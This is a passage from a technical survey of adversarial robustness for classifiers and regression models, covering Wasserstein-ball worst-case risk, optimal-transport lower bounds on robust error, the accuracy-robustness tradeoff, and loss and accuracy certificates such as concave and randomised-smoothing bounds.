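Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, found a single formula for the worst-case risk on a training sample for every order from 2 to ∞:

max over t₁, …, tₙ ≥ 0 of (1/n) Σ ( |eᵢ| + tᵢ‖θ‖∗ )², subject to (1/n) Σ tᵢᵖ ≤ εᵖ.

Here eᵢ is the error on example i, tᵢ is the distance the adversary moves that example's input, and ‖θ‖∗ is the dual of the norm that measures the moves. For p = ∞, every tᵢ equals ε and the problem is ordinary adversarial training. For p = 2, the maximum has the closed form derived above, with the sample average in place of R. For p < 2, the worst-case risk under squared loss is infinite, because an adversary could move a tiny fraction of the data very far and the loss would grow faster than the transport cost.

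The formula let them extend proofs about adversarial training to all these orders. Their main result concerns the in-sample error, which is the average squared difference between the fitted and true predictions at the training inputs. If every feature value is at most M in size and the noise is Gaussian, they recommend a radius of

ε = K M √( log(d/η) / n ),

where K is a constant that depends on the norm and η sets the allowed probability of failure. With high probability, the in-sample error then falls at least as fast as 1/√n. If moves are measured by the largest change to any feature, only a few true coefficients are non-zero, and the features are not too strongly correlated, it falls at least as fast as 1/n.

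Choosing this radius doesn't require knowing the noise level. The proof needs ε to exceed

2‖Xᵀw‖ / ( n^(1/p) ‖w‖_q ),

where the rows of X are the training inputs, w is the vector of noise values and 1/p + 1/q = 1. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the requirement stays the same. The square-root LASSO shares this property, but the ordinary LASSO does not, and its penalty has to be adjusted to the noise.

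The recommended radius can still be large. If each feature lies between −1 and 1, perturbations are measured by the largest change to any feature, d = 100 and η = 0.01, the radius is about 0.11 for 10,000 examples and 0.34 for 1,000. It is also a poor guide to security, because it shrinks as data accumulate, while an attacker's power doesn't depend on the size of the training set. The bias caused by the recommended radius disappears as the radius shrinks. Protecting against a fixed ε causes a bias that remains however much data there are, which is why the tradeoff front remains even without sampling error.

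Stefansson and colleagues also show that predicting 0 is optimal exactly when ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/(n^(1/p)‖y‖_q), where y is the vector of training outputs. For large samples in the worked example, this gives the thresholds found above, 0.707 for order 2 and 0.886 for order ∞. They also show that when there are more features than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, the trained model fits every training output exactly if ε is small enough, and it has the smallest dual norm of all the models that do. Order 2 usually allows exact fitting up to a larger ε than the higher orders, which all share the same threshold.

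In-sample error fell at the predicted rates in simulations with orders 2, 3, 6 and ∞. The order therefore seems to matter little when the radius is used only to control sampling error. The simulations did not compare the orders against an attacker with a fixed budget.

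## Which robust errors are unavoidable, and which are not

Some robust error is unavoidable when the classes lie so close together that no classifier can correctly classify every input the adversary perturbs. A tradeoff exists only if minimising robust error means accepting more clean error than necessary, so unavoidable robust error doesn't create one by itself. Optimal transport gives an exact formula for the minimum robust error over all classifiers, whereas the Pareto fronts for two Gaussian classes compared only linear ones.

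### Pairing the two classes

Take two equally likely classes, cats and dogs, and a pointwise adversary. If a cat and a dog are at most 2ε apart, the adversary can move both to the point halfway between them. A classifier gives that point a single label, so it gets at least one of the two wrong. Now use a coupling to pair all the cats with all the dogs. Any classifier gets at least half the mass in the close pairs wrong, and the coupling with the most close pairs gives the best bound. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that some classifier attains it:

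least robust error = ½(1 − D).

D is the smallest possible share of pairs more than 2ε apart when one class is matched with the other. At ε = 0, D is the total variation distance between the classes, and the formula gives the Bayes error, the lowest clean error any classifier can have. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gave a simpler proof.

For example, suppose three cats are on a line at 0, 1 and 2, and three dogs are at 0.8, 2.5 and 5, with ε = 0.5. A coupling can form at most two close pairs, such as 1 with 0.8 and 2 with 2.5, so D and the least robust error are both 1/3. A classifier that answers "cat" below 3.5 and "dog" above it achieves this error, because it gets only the dogs at 0.8 and 2.5 wrong. Every finite sample has a classifier that achieves the least robust error given by D. By a theorem of König and Egerváry, the largest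 number of close pairs that share no points equals the smallest number of points whose removal leaves no close pair. The classifier misclassifies those points and gets all the others right under every attack.

A distributional adversary of finite order can force more errors. Suppose the cats are spread evenly between 0 and 1, all the dogs are at 0, and ε = ¼. Half the cats are within 2ε of the dogs, so the pointwise adversary can force an error of 25%. An adversary of order 1 can halve every cat's position and spread the dogs evenly between 0 and ½. Both changes move mass by ¼ on average and make the classes identical, so the error is 50%. (Pydi and Jog use this example with ε = ¾, but at that radius the pointwise adversary also forces 50%.)

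With more than two classes, it is not enough to consider the classes in pairs. Kim and Kwon describe an extension based on multimarginal transport, which couples all the class distributions at once and allows for an adversary that moves several classes to the same point. Suppose three equally likely classes each occupy one point. If the adversary can move all three to the same place, the lowest possible error is 2/3. If it can bring any two together but never all three, a classifier can reduce the error to 1/2 by choosing at random between the two possible labels.

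### Gaussian classes with and without a tradeoff

Suppose two classes have Gaussian inputs with means −1 and 1, both with variance 1. The best classifier on clean inputs predicts the sign of x and has an error of Φ(−1) = 15.9%. At ε = 0.5, the adversary can move every input half a unit towards the other class, which raises this classifier's error to Φ(−0.5) = 30.9%.

No classifier has a lower robust error. If we shift the left-hand class by 2ε = 1, its mean becomes 0 and 61.7% of the area under its density curve overlaps with the other class's curve. A coupling can therefore pair 61.7% of the mass at a distance of exactly 1, so D is at most 0.383 and the robust error is at least ½(1 − 0.383) = 30.9%. The attack nearly doubles the unavoidable error, but the same classifier is best with and without it, so there is no tradeoff between accuracy and robustness.

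Pydi and Jog prove that this holds as long as ε is less than half the distance between the means, which here means ε < 1. At ε = 1.5, predicting the sign of x gives a robust error of 69%, while a classifier that ignores the input has an error of 50%.

Unequal variances can create a tradeoff at much smaller radii. Suppose both means are 0 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. The best classifier assigns inputs beyond some cut-off distance from 0 to the wider class. Pydi and Jog give an equation for the cut-off, and its solution depends on ε. For ε = 0.5:

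| Cut-off | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36, best on clean data | 33.9% | 51.9% |
| 2.35, best under attack | 38.9% | 45.5% |

The two densities are equal at 1.36. With the cut-off there, an attack can only just push narrow-class inputs at 0.86 and wide-class inputs at 1.86 across it. The narrow class is denser at 0.86 than the wide class is at 1.86, so moving the cut-off outwards reduces the robust error.

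In higher dimensions, Bhagoji and colleagues show that a linear classifier minimises robust error whenever two equally likely Gaussian classes share a covariance matrix and the allowed perturbations form a closed, convex, symmetric set. In the earlier example with class means ±(1.5, 0.5), ignoring the weaker feature gave a robust error of 15.9%. No nonlinear rule can do better, so the tradeoff there comes from a mismatch between the adversary's norm and the shape of the data, not from restricting the model to linear rules.

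### Many weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which every highly accurate classifier is fragile. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches y 51% of the time, but the sign of the average of all of them matches y 99.9% of the time.

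An adversary who can move each feature by ε = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average of the weak features then has the right sign only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that if ε ≥ 2η, any classifier with a clean error of at most δ has

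robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack. The proof compares attacked inputs from one class with ordinary inputs from the other. Their weak features have the same distribution and only the strong feature differs, so an input is at most p/(1 − p) = 19 times as likely to occur as an attacked example of one class as it is to occur as an ordinary example of the other. Whenever the classifier labels the attacked example correctly, it gives the identical ordinary example the wrong label. It mislabels only 1% of ordinary inputs, so it can label at most 19 × 1% = 19% of attacked inputs correctly.

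The result holds for any type of classifier and any amount of data, but only if the strong feature is imperfect. If p were 1, that feature alone would give perfect clean and robust accuracy. The condition ε ≥ 2η matters less, because at ε = η the adversary can already reduce the mean of every weak feature to zero. The best robust accuracy is then 95%, while the robust accuracy of the best clean classifier drops to about two-thirds.

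The size of the attack is more questionable. A move of 0.06 is 6% of a weak feature's standard deviation, but over 10,000 features the moves add up to a Euclidean distance of 6, the same as the distance between the two class means. At a typical attacked input, the odds favour the other label by more than three million to one, so someone who knew the distribution perfectly would choose that label. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) rejects the example because, under its definition, these inputs are not proper adversarial examples. The theorem is correct for an adversary who alters the input after the label has been fixed. It can explain the behaviour of image classifiers only if small pixel changes can destroy the evidence for an image's label in the same way.

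### Are image classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images of different classes come to each other. Each distance below is the largest difference between two images in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Twice the usual ε | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training images |
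|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

They left out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images from the last two datasets. Every distance is greater than 2ε, so every pair of images from different classes has a matching cost of 1, and the lowest possible robust error on these samples is zero. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class achieves this. An image is at distance 0 from its own class and more than 2ε from the others, so after a move of up to ε its own class is still the nearest. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff in image classification is not intrinsic.

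The measurements are much weaker evidence than this suggests. In a set of 50,000 images of random noise with random labels, any two images would almost certainly differ by far more than 0.212 in some pixel. The set would therefore pass the same test, yet no classifier could beat chance on new images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separated samples do not prove that the distribution is separated. They argue that close pairs must be rare, since none appear in the test sets, but a test set of noise images would almost certainly contain none either.

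The transport bound has the same limitation. Bhagoji and colleagues computed it for 2,000 training images from each of two classes. When perturbations were limited by Euclidean distance, PGD-trained networks had higher error rates than the bound, and the difference grew with ε, especially on CIFAR-10. But a bound computed from a sample is too low on average, because the best classifier for a sample can fit chance patterns in it. Some of the difference may therefore be unavoidable error on new images.

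Human vision is a better argument that images allow both clean and robust accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that researchers usually choose perturbations that people cannot see, so a person is already an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues observe, however, that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that robust accuracy can be high, but not that it can match the best clean accuracy.

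### Correct examples that make a model worse

Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the tradeoff to limited data. They show that adding altered examples with correct labels can increase clean error even when a model with no clean or robust error exists.

Suppose the true linear rule has coefficients (1, 0, 1) and there is no noise. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Many rules fit it, and the learner picks the one with the smallest coefficients, (0, 0, 1). If training also includes an altered input, (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is 1, the smallest rule that fits both is (½, ½, 1). The error in the first coefficient falls from 1 to ½, but the second coefficient, which was right, is now wrong by ½. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero and variances of 1, 10 and 1, the clean risk rises from 1 to (1 + 10)/4 = 2.75. With enough varied examples to determine all three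 coefficients, training with or without the altered input would find the true rule.

Their remedy is robust self-training. A model trained in the ordinary way labels a large set of unlabelled inputs, and adversarial training then uses both the original and the newly labelled data. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, they prove that the resulting model's clean error is no higher than the ordinary model's, and that its robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes that the allowed perturbations never change the correct output.

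Adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10 raised the clean accuracy of PGD training from 87.3% to 91.8%, and its accuracy under a 20-step attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. The extra photographs also raised the clean accuracy of ordinary training, from 95.2% to 96.4% with self-training. The gap in clean accuracy between the two methods therefore shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6. Comparing PGD training with the extra photographs to ordinary training without them gives a gap of 3.4 points, which understates the loss.

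Other results fit this explanation less well. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training lost less clean accuracy as they added labelled CIFAR-10 images. Tsipras and colleagues had found that it raised clean accuracy on small training sets, especially for MNIST, and lowered it on large ones. Both patterns are possible. In concurrent work cited by Raghunathan and colleagues, Min and colleagues proved for simple models that, with a weak adversary, the loss in clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. With an adversary strong enough to change the true answer, the tradeoff remains even with unlimited data, as in the example with many weak features.

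Yang and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence for the data explanation than their distance measurements are for separation. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network was 99.8% accurate on clean training images and about 93% accurate on attacked ones. On test images, those accuracies fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. The network could fit both clean and attacked training images, so its main problem was generalising to new ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, raised the robust accuracy of a TRADES network from 48.6% to 52.3% and slightly raised its clean accuracy. For the PGD-trained network, it improved only clean accuracy.

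### A loss that penalises the truth

In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) attribute the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy to the usual robust loss, which compares the prediction at an altered input with the label probabilities at the original input. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 at one input and 0.6 at another within ε of it. A model that reports both probabilities exactly still has a worst-case Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least 0.23 at the first input. To reduce this divergence, the model has to make its predictions more uniform than the true probabilities.

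Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares each prediction with the true probabilities at the same altered input. The true probabilities then have zero loss and are optimal for both clean and robust risk. In practice nobody knows how those probabilities change around an image. Pang and colleagues therefore bound SCORE in terms of the usual robust loss. If a distance that obeys the triangle inequality measures the difference between predictions, then

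|usual robust loss − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ usual robust loss + C,

where C is the average, over inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities within ε. Reducing the usual loss helps at first, but once it falls below C, reducing it further forces SCORE upwards. Pang and colleagues suggest that this contributes to robust overfitting.

The argument applies to predicted probabilities more than to errors. In tests, Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable label stays the same throughout the ball around each image. The usual robust error and its SCORE version are then identical, and a model that predicts the true probabilities minimises both. If that label does change, the two definitions count different predictions as errors. In the Gaussian example, the usual definition gives an unavoidable error of 30.9%, but under SCORE, predicting the sign of x is always right. In an attack, the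 original label is usually the one that matters, because a stop sign with stickers on it is still a stop sign. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* rejects an even looser definition, which requires only that predictions stay constant, because a classifier that always gives the same answer would satisfy it.

The experiments also do not test SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues kept the usual comparison with the original label and replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence with squared error. For a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, this change and a cap on the loss raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.8% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 49.6%. For a larger network trained with a million synthetic images, clean accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% with almost no change in robustness. Much of the second gain came from lowering the TRADES weight β,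 since squared error with β = 6 gave only 86.6% clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues concede that a tradeoff remains when data are limited.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, relax the training target in another way. They add a dummy class for each real one, let the network assign attacked images to it, and then convert dummy answers back to real labels. This may make training easier, but the network and the conversion together still form one classifier, so the transport bound applies to it unchanged. They also compared networks trained by four methods and found that up to 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 test images fooled all four. These shared failures do not prove that the images are impossible to classify robustly, because the networks had the same architecture and training data.

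### More data and larger networks

Extra training data have helped most consistently. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained one architecture with and without 500,000 additional photographs, which an ordinary classifier had labelled. Clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.9% and robust accuracy from 50.8% to 58.4%, though the runs with more data also processed about twice as many images in total.

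Synthetic images and larger networks also help. In results that Pang and colleagues collected from earlier work, using a larger network with the same million synthetic images raised clean accuracy from 86.0% to 86.9% and robust accuracy from 60.7% to 63.6%. A network of the larger size, trained for longer and with 100 million synthetic images, reached 88.7% clean accuracy and 66.1% robust accuracy.

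Robust training on CIFAR-10 can now match the clean accuracy of older, ordinarily trained networks. By 2025, the robust vision transformer of Wu and colleagues had 95.8% clean accuracy, slightly above the 95.2% of the ordinary network that Mądry and colleagues used as a baseline in 2017. A stricter test would compare the transformer with an ordinarily trained one of the same size, using the same data. With the same robust architecture, a heavier TRADES weight still reduced clean accuracy.

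The remaining robust error is much larger. The transformer still misclassified a quarter of the test images under AutoAttack, and the best CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench in April 2026 misclassified more than half. Since the known CIFAR-10 samples are fully separated at this radius, the transport formula gives no reason to think those errors are unavoidable. They could still be unavoidable, because the distance between the nearest cat and dog in a sample tells us little about images outside it.

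## Certificates for the average loss over a Wasserstein ball

Whether or not a robust error is avoidable in principle, a user needs to know how badly one particular trained network can do. Weak duality gives an upper bound. For any transport price γ ≥ 0 and order p = 2,

worst-case loss within radius ε ≤ γε² + average of φγ.

The bound holds for any network, however it was trained. But it requires an average over P₀, the distribution at the centre of the ball, and nobody knows P₀ exactly. Sinha and colleagues therefore proved a version that uses the training sample.

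### The population certificate

Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and M. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the following holds for every θ, γ and ε at once:

worst-case loss within ε of P₀ ≤ γε² + (1/n) Σ φγ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + eₙ(t).

The first term is the penalty for using the whole budget, and the second is the average surrogate over the n training examples. The third, eₙ(t), accounts for the difference between the sample and P₀. One part depends on the confidence level and is proportional to M√(t/n), where t = 3 gives 95% confidence. The other part depends on how many different loss functions the network can produce, as measured by covering numbers. A covering number is the smallest number of functions needed for every loss function in the class to be within a given distance of at least one of them at every input.

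The theorem has to hold for every θ because the network was trained on the same examples, and this loosens the guarantee. If the loss changes at a bounded rate in θ, the term that accounts for every θ grows like √(k/n) for a network with k parameters and n training examples. With a million parameters and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, √(k/n) is 4.1 before constants, whereas guessing uniformly among ten labels has a cross-entropy of only 2.3. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be too large for security-critical uses.

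Apart from eₙ(t), the certificate is tightest at one radius. For a fixed γ, the bound is the supporting line from the duality proof. It touches the curve of exact worst-case losses for the sample where the budget ε² equals the average squared distance that the adversary moves the examples at that γ. For the earlier example with loss z²/2 and a single data point at 1, setting γ = 2 gives:

| Radius ε | Exact worst-case loss | Certificate |
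|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 1/3 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.67 |

A user can recompute the bound for another radius with a different γ. Larger radii need a smaller γ, which makes the surrogate harder to compute.

Sinha and colleagues plotted the certificate for MNIST and for a small artificial problem, in which a network with two hidden layers separated points near the centre of a plane from points further out. In both plots the certificate nearly equalled the worst-case test loss near the radius reached in training, and stayed above it elsewhere. But they left out eₙ(t), so the plotted line is not the bound the theorem proves for P₀. They also estimated the worst-case test loss with the same kind of penalised search. The plots are good evidence that training and test losses behave alike, but weaker evidence of a usable guarantee for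 new images.

### A certificate for a fixed test set

Duality holds for any distribution, including a test set with equal weight on each image. Centring the ball there removes the need for eₙ(t):

average pointwise worst-case loss ≤ worst-case loss over the ball ≤ γε² + average of φγ over the test images.

The first inequality means that the certificate also covers an adversary who can move each image by at most ε. The guarantee applies only to these test images and altered versions of them.

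A held-out test set can also support a statement about P₀ without covering numbers. If the user fixes the network and γ in advance, the surrogates are independent values between 0 and M. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, their mean over 10,000 images plus 0.012M is then an upper bound on their expected value under P₀ with 95% confidence.

### The surrogate has to be a true maximum

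All these bounds require the exact value of φγ or an upper bound on it. Gradient ascent finds one altered input, where the penalised loss is at most φγ, so a certificate calculated from that loss could be false. In the earlier example with two peaks, ascent from one of the points reached a penalised loss of about 126, while the true maximum was at least 415.

Strong concavity solves this problem. Let L again be the smoothness constant of the loss in its input, and suppose 2γ > L. If ascent stops at a point where the penalised loss has value v and gradient G, then

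φγ ≤ v + ‖G‖² / (2(2γ − L)).

With the extra term added, the value reached by an unfinished search becomes a valid upper bound. In the example with loss z²/2, L = 1 and γ = 2, taking no steps leaves v = ½ and G = 1. The bound is then ½ + 1/6 = 2/3, which is exactly φγ.

The bound on curvature has to hold throughout the region that could contain the maximum, not just at the original image, because a loss can be almost flat around an image and have a high peak some distance away. The adversary never gains more than M, so it never moves an image further than √(M/γ). If M = 5 and γ = 0.37 (roughly the value in the MNIST experiment), this distance is 3.7, or 40% of the average length of an image vector. A proof would need to bound the curvature everywhere within that distance of each image.

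Sinha and colleagues checked curvature only at the data points, so their figure of 98% strong concavity on MNIST is encouraging but does not certify the other points in the surrounding balls. If a full check succeeded for 98% of the images, using M in place of φγ for the rest would still give a valid certificate. With M = 5, this would add at most 0.1 to the average. With failures at 10% of the images, as in the experiment with a larger budget, it could add 0.5, making the result almost useless for a classifier.

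### From loss to error

Dividing a bound on worst-case cross-entropy by log 2, or 0.693, gives the bound on error derived earlier. If a certificate limits the worst-case mean loss to 0.2, the error under any distribution in the ball is at most

0.2 / 0.693 = 28.9%.

This figure would equal the true error only if every wrong prediction were a tie between two labels and every correct prediction had zero loss. Networks usually behave differently. If wrong predictions have an average loss of 2 and correct ones an average of 0.1, for example, a mean loss of 0.2 corresponds to an error of 5.3%. The conversion gives a higher figure because it must hold even when all the loss comes from predictions that are barely wrong.

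Capping the loss at log 2 before computing the certificate would tighten the bound on the error rate. Errors still have a loss of at least log 2, so the conversion remains valid, but very wrong predictions no longer inflate the average. In the example just given, the mean capped loss is 0.131, and dividing by 0.693 gives a bound of 18.9%. The cap also preserves concavity, because the minimum of two concave functions is concave. Most of the remaining slack comes from the small losses on correct predictions.

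Cross-entropy can also rank models in a different order from their worst-case error, as the earlier examples showed. Le and colleagues note that their theorem on this still holds if all inputs lie in a bounded ball.

### The Lipschitz certificate

If the loss rises by at most K for each unit of distance that an input moves, then for order 1

worst-case loss ≤ clean risk + Kε.

This is the dual bound with γ = K. Moving a point then never raises the loss by more than the penalty for the move, so φγ equals the ordinary loss and no maximisation is needed. The bound also holds for Wasserstein balls of every higher order, because those balls are smaller. It is exact for some linear models.

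The usual way to find a valid K for a deep network is to multiply the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. This product can be far larger than the true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies two features by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer can stretch a change tenfold, so the product is 100, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. At a radius of 0.01, using K = 100 adds 1 to the certified loss, while the true constant would add 0.01.

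Even the best possible K describes only the steepest part of the loss. A loss that rises at a rate of 100 and levels off after an increase of 2 has K = 100. At ε = 0.1, the Lipschitz certificate adds Kε = 10, five times as much as the loss can rise.

### Concave certificates

Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, replaced the straight line Kε with a curve. Let Δ(t) be the largest increase in loss that a move of at most t can cause, starting from any training point. Let C be the lowest concave curve that never goes below Δ. For order 1,

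worst-case loss ≤ clean risk + C(ε).

The proof starts from a coupling whose average transport distance is at most ε. Moving mass a distance t raises its loss by at most Δ(t) ≤ C(t). Since C is concave, the average of C(t) is at most C of the average distance, which is at most C(ε), so the average loss rises by at most C(ε). For order p, the same argument applies with the p-th power of the distance and a budget of εᵖ.

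The curve must be concave because the adversary can split mass. Suppose the zero-one loss jumps from 0 to 1 at distance 0.5 from a single data point. Then Δ(0.1) is zero, but an order-1 adversary with ε = 0.1 can move a fifth of the mass across the boundary. The concave curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at distance 0.5, so C(0.1) = 0.2, which is the exact worst-case average loss. The Lipschitz certificate is infinite here because of the jump.

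With more than one data point, the certificate treats every point as if it were as vulnerable as the most vulnerable one. Take the earlier four points at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 from the decision boundary, with p = 1 and ε = 0.25. The true worst-case error is 80%, but C reaches 1 at a distance of 0.1, so the certificate is 100%. Chu also gives a lower bound, here 69%, from an adversary who uses the same budget on each point. In a large dataset, some correctly classified point will probably lie very close to the boundary, which makes the upper bound on error useless even at small radii.

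Calculating Δ exactly is intractable for most networks. Chu therefore uses a concave upper bound, called an adversarial score, on how far each layer's output can move when its input moves by t. Feeding each layer's bound into the next layer's gives a bound for the whole network. The table gives some values for single functions. Tanh is an activation that levels off at −1 and 1, and the square-root loss is the square root of the absolute error.

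| Function and limit | t = 0.1 | t = 1 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, Lipschitz | 0.100 | 1 | 10 |
| Tanh, concave | 0.100 | 0.92 | 2.00 |
| ReLU, either method | 0.100 | 1 | 10 |
| Square-root loss, Lipschitz | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Square-root loss, concave | 0.32 | 1 | 3.16 |

The improvement comes from functions that level off, and it is large only when the change in their input is large. Chu finds similar improvements for softmax and for layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size. The limits for linear layers, ReLU and cross-entropy stay the same. For an ordinary ReLU classifier trained with cross-entropy, the layer-by-layer method therefore still gives the product of stretching factors, which is a loose bound.

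Chu's regression experiment used a more favourable network, with two layers of 16 tanh units, to predict the travel time to the centre of Madrid from the coordinates of 1,000 points on the road network. The adversary could also change the recorded travel times, by up to 10 units on average if it used its whole budget on them. Over radii from 0 to 0.001, the concave certificate was lower than the Lipschitz certificate and levelled off as the radius grew. It also fluctuated less during training than the first-order gradient estimate, which is not an upper bound. The comparison did not include the exact worst-case loss, so it does not show how far the certificates are above that loss.

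A second experiment trained convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images with one-step attacks. The gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply with the depth or width of the network. This result is relevant to Chu's separate theory of generalisation, but the experiment did not measure certified error, so there is still no evidence that concave certificates are tight enough for image classifiers.

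### Random noise as a limit on lost accuracy

A randomised classifier can avoid both the search for φγ and the conversion from loss to error. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022), the classifier randomly alters each input and then makes one prediction. If two inputs are close, their randomly altered versions have overlapping distributions, so the chance of a correct answer must be similar for both.

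Let ψ(t) be a concave, increasing limit on the total variation distance between those distributions for images a distance t apart. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions can give to any event. "The classifier answers correctly" is such an event, so moving an image by t changes its chance of a correct answer by at most ψ(t). Averaging over a coupling, as in the proof for concave certificates, gives

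accuracy after the shift ≥ accuracy before the shift − ψ(ε)

for every distribution within order-1 distance ε. Both accuracies are for the randomised classifier. The result needs no assumption about the network inside it.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and Euclidean distance,

ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1,

which is about 0.4ε/σ for small ε. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate on images with noise of σ = 0.5. At ε = 0.25 its accuracy can fall by at most 19.7 points, to 60.3%. Doubling the noise would halve the possible fall to 9.9 points, but the classifier would probably start from a lower accuracy because the images would be harder to recognise.

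### Colour, hue and brightness

Small balls in pixel distance exclude changes like the brighter camera described earlier. Kumar and colleagues solve this by measuring distance in the settings of a transformation. A colour shift has one setting each for red, green and blue. It multiplies each channel by 2 raised to the power of its setting, then rescales the image to a maximum intensity of 1. Doubling the red channel is therefore a shift of size 1, however much the pixel values change. With Gaussian noise of σ = 10 in these settings, one of the levels they used, such a shift can reduce accuracy by at most 4 points.

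They certified a ResNet-110, a deep image network, on CIFAR-10:

| Shift | Random alteration before prediction | Largest possible fall in accuracy | Best certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Gaussian noise in the three channel settings | 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1 | Falls with ε |
| Colour | Keep one random channel, rescaled | 0 | 87.1% at every ε |
| Hue | Rotate all hues by a random angle | 0 | 87.9% at every ε |
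| Brightness and saturation | Uniform noise between 0 and a in both settings | ε/a, up to 1 | Falls with ε |

The two results are constant because the random step removes the information that the shift changes. If the classifier first rotates every hue by a uniformly random angle, an earlier rotation doesn't change the distribution of images the network receives. The certified accuracy is then the accuracy on randomly rotated images. Choosing one colour channel and rescaling it likewise removes any earlier change in the balance between channels.

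These certificates are strong, but only for the named transformation. No rotation of all the hues changes just one pixel, so an image with one slightly altered pixel is infinitely far from the original under the hue distance and lies outside every ball. The certificates may also fail to cover real changes in lighting, which can affect some parts of an image more than others. The method requires that applying two transformations in turn be equivalent to applying one with their settings added together. This holds for these three transformations but would be hard to arrange for weather or facial expressions.

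Calculating a certificate took about 25 seconds, using 100,000 random samples and 99.9% confidence. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so the samples must repeat some images. The confidence level is therefore best read as applying to that collection of images.

### Adversarial attacks and poisoned data

Kumar and colleagues also certified accuracy under attacks limited by the average Euclidean change to an image. For comparison, they attacked an undefended network with a method that looks for the smallest change causing an error. Their attacker skipped images that needed a change above some threshold to save the budget for easier targets, much like the knapsack solution. The noisy classifier's certified accuracy was well above the undefended network's accuracy under this attack. The comparison is convincing because the first figure is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy and the second is an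 upper bound.

People sometimes alter images before publishing them, for example to protect privacy, so that a network trained on them does well on similarly altered images but fails on ordinary ones. By the same inequality, if the alterations average at most ε, the randomised classifier's accuracy on ordinary images is at least its accuracy on altered validation images minus ψ(ε). In the CIFAR-10 tests, the two accuracies stayed close even for large alterations. The noise defeated the protection, but it also substantially lowered accuracy on both kinds of image.

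### Noise that smooths the loss

Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, had earlier made the surrogate computable for ReLU networks by averaging the loss over Gaussian noise added to the input. If the original loss lies between 0 and M, the gradient of the averaged loss changes by at most 2M/σ² times the distance moved, even if the network has kinks. The penalised loss is then strongly concave whenever γ > M/σ², and the dual bound applies as before.

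With M = 1 and σ = 0.1, this condition requires γ above 100, but Yang and colleagues trained with values between 0.25 and 5. The theorem therefore does not establish concavity at those values, although the averaged loss may be much smoother than the general bound suggests.

The noise also counts towards the Wasserstein budget. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.1 in each of 3,072 pixel values has an average squared length of 30.7, or a radius of 5.5. The paper reports a radius of 0.92 for one such network, so its calculation seems to have left out the noise, even though its formula for the radius includes it. Counting the noise also weakens the theorem that, at equal radius, the noisy classifier's worst-case loss never exceeds the original network's, because the noisy distributions are only some of those in the ball and the adversary has less budget left for deliberate changes.

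Under a 20-step PGD attack at that radius, the noise-trained network was 66.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.4% for TRADES. The distributional certificate does not guarantee these accuracies.

### Protection for groups and single inputs

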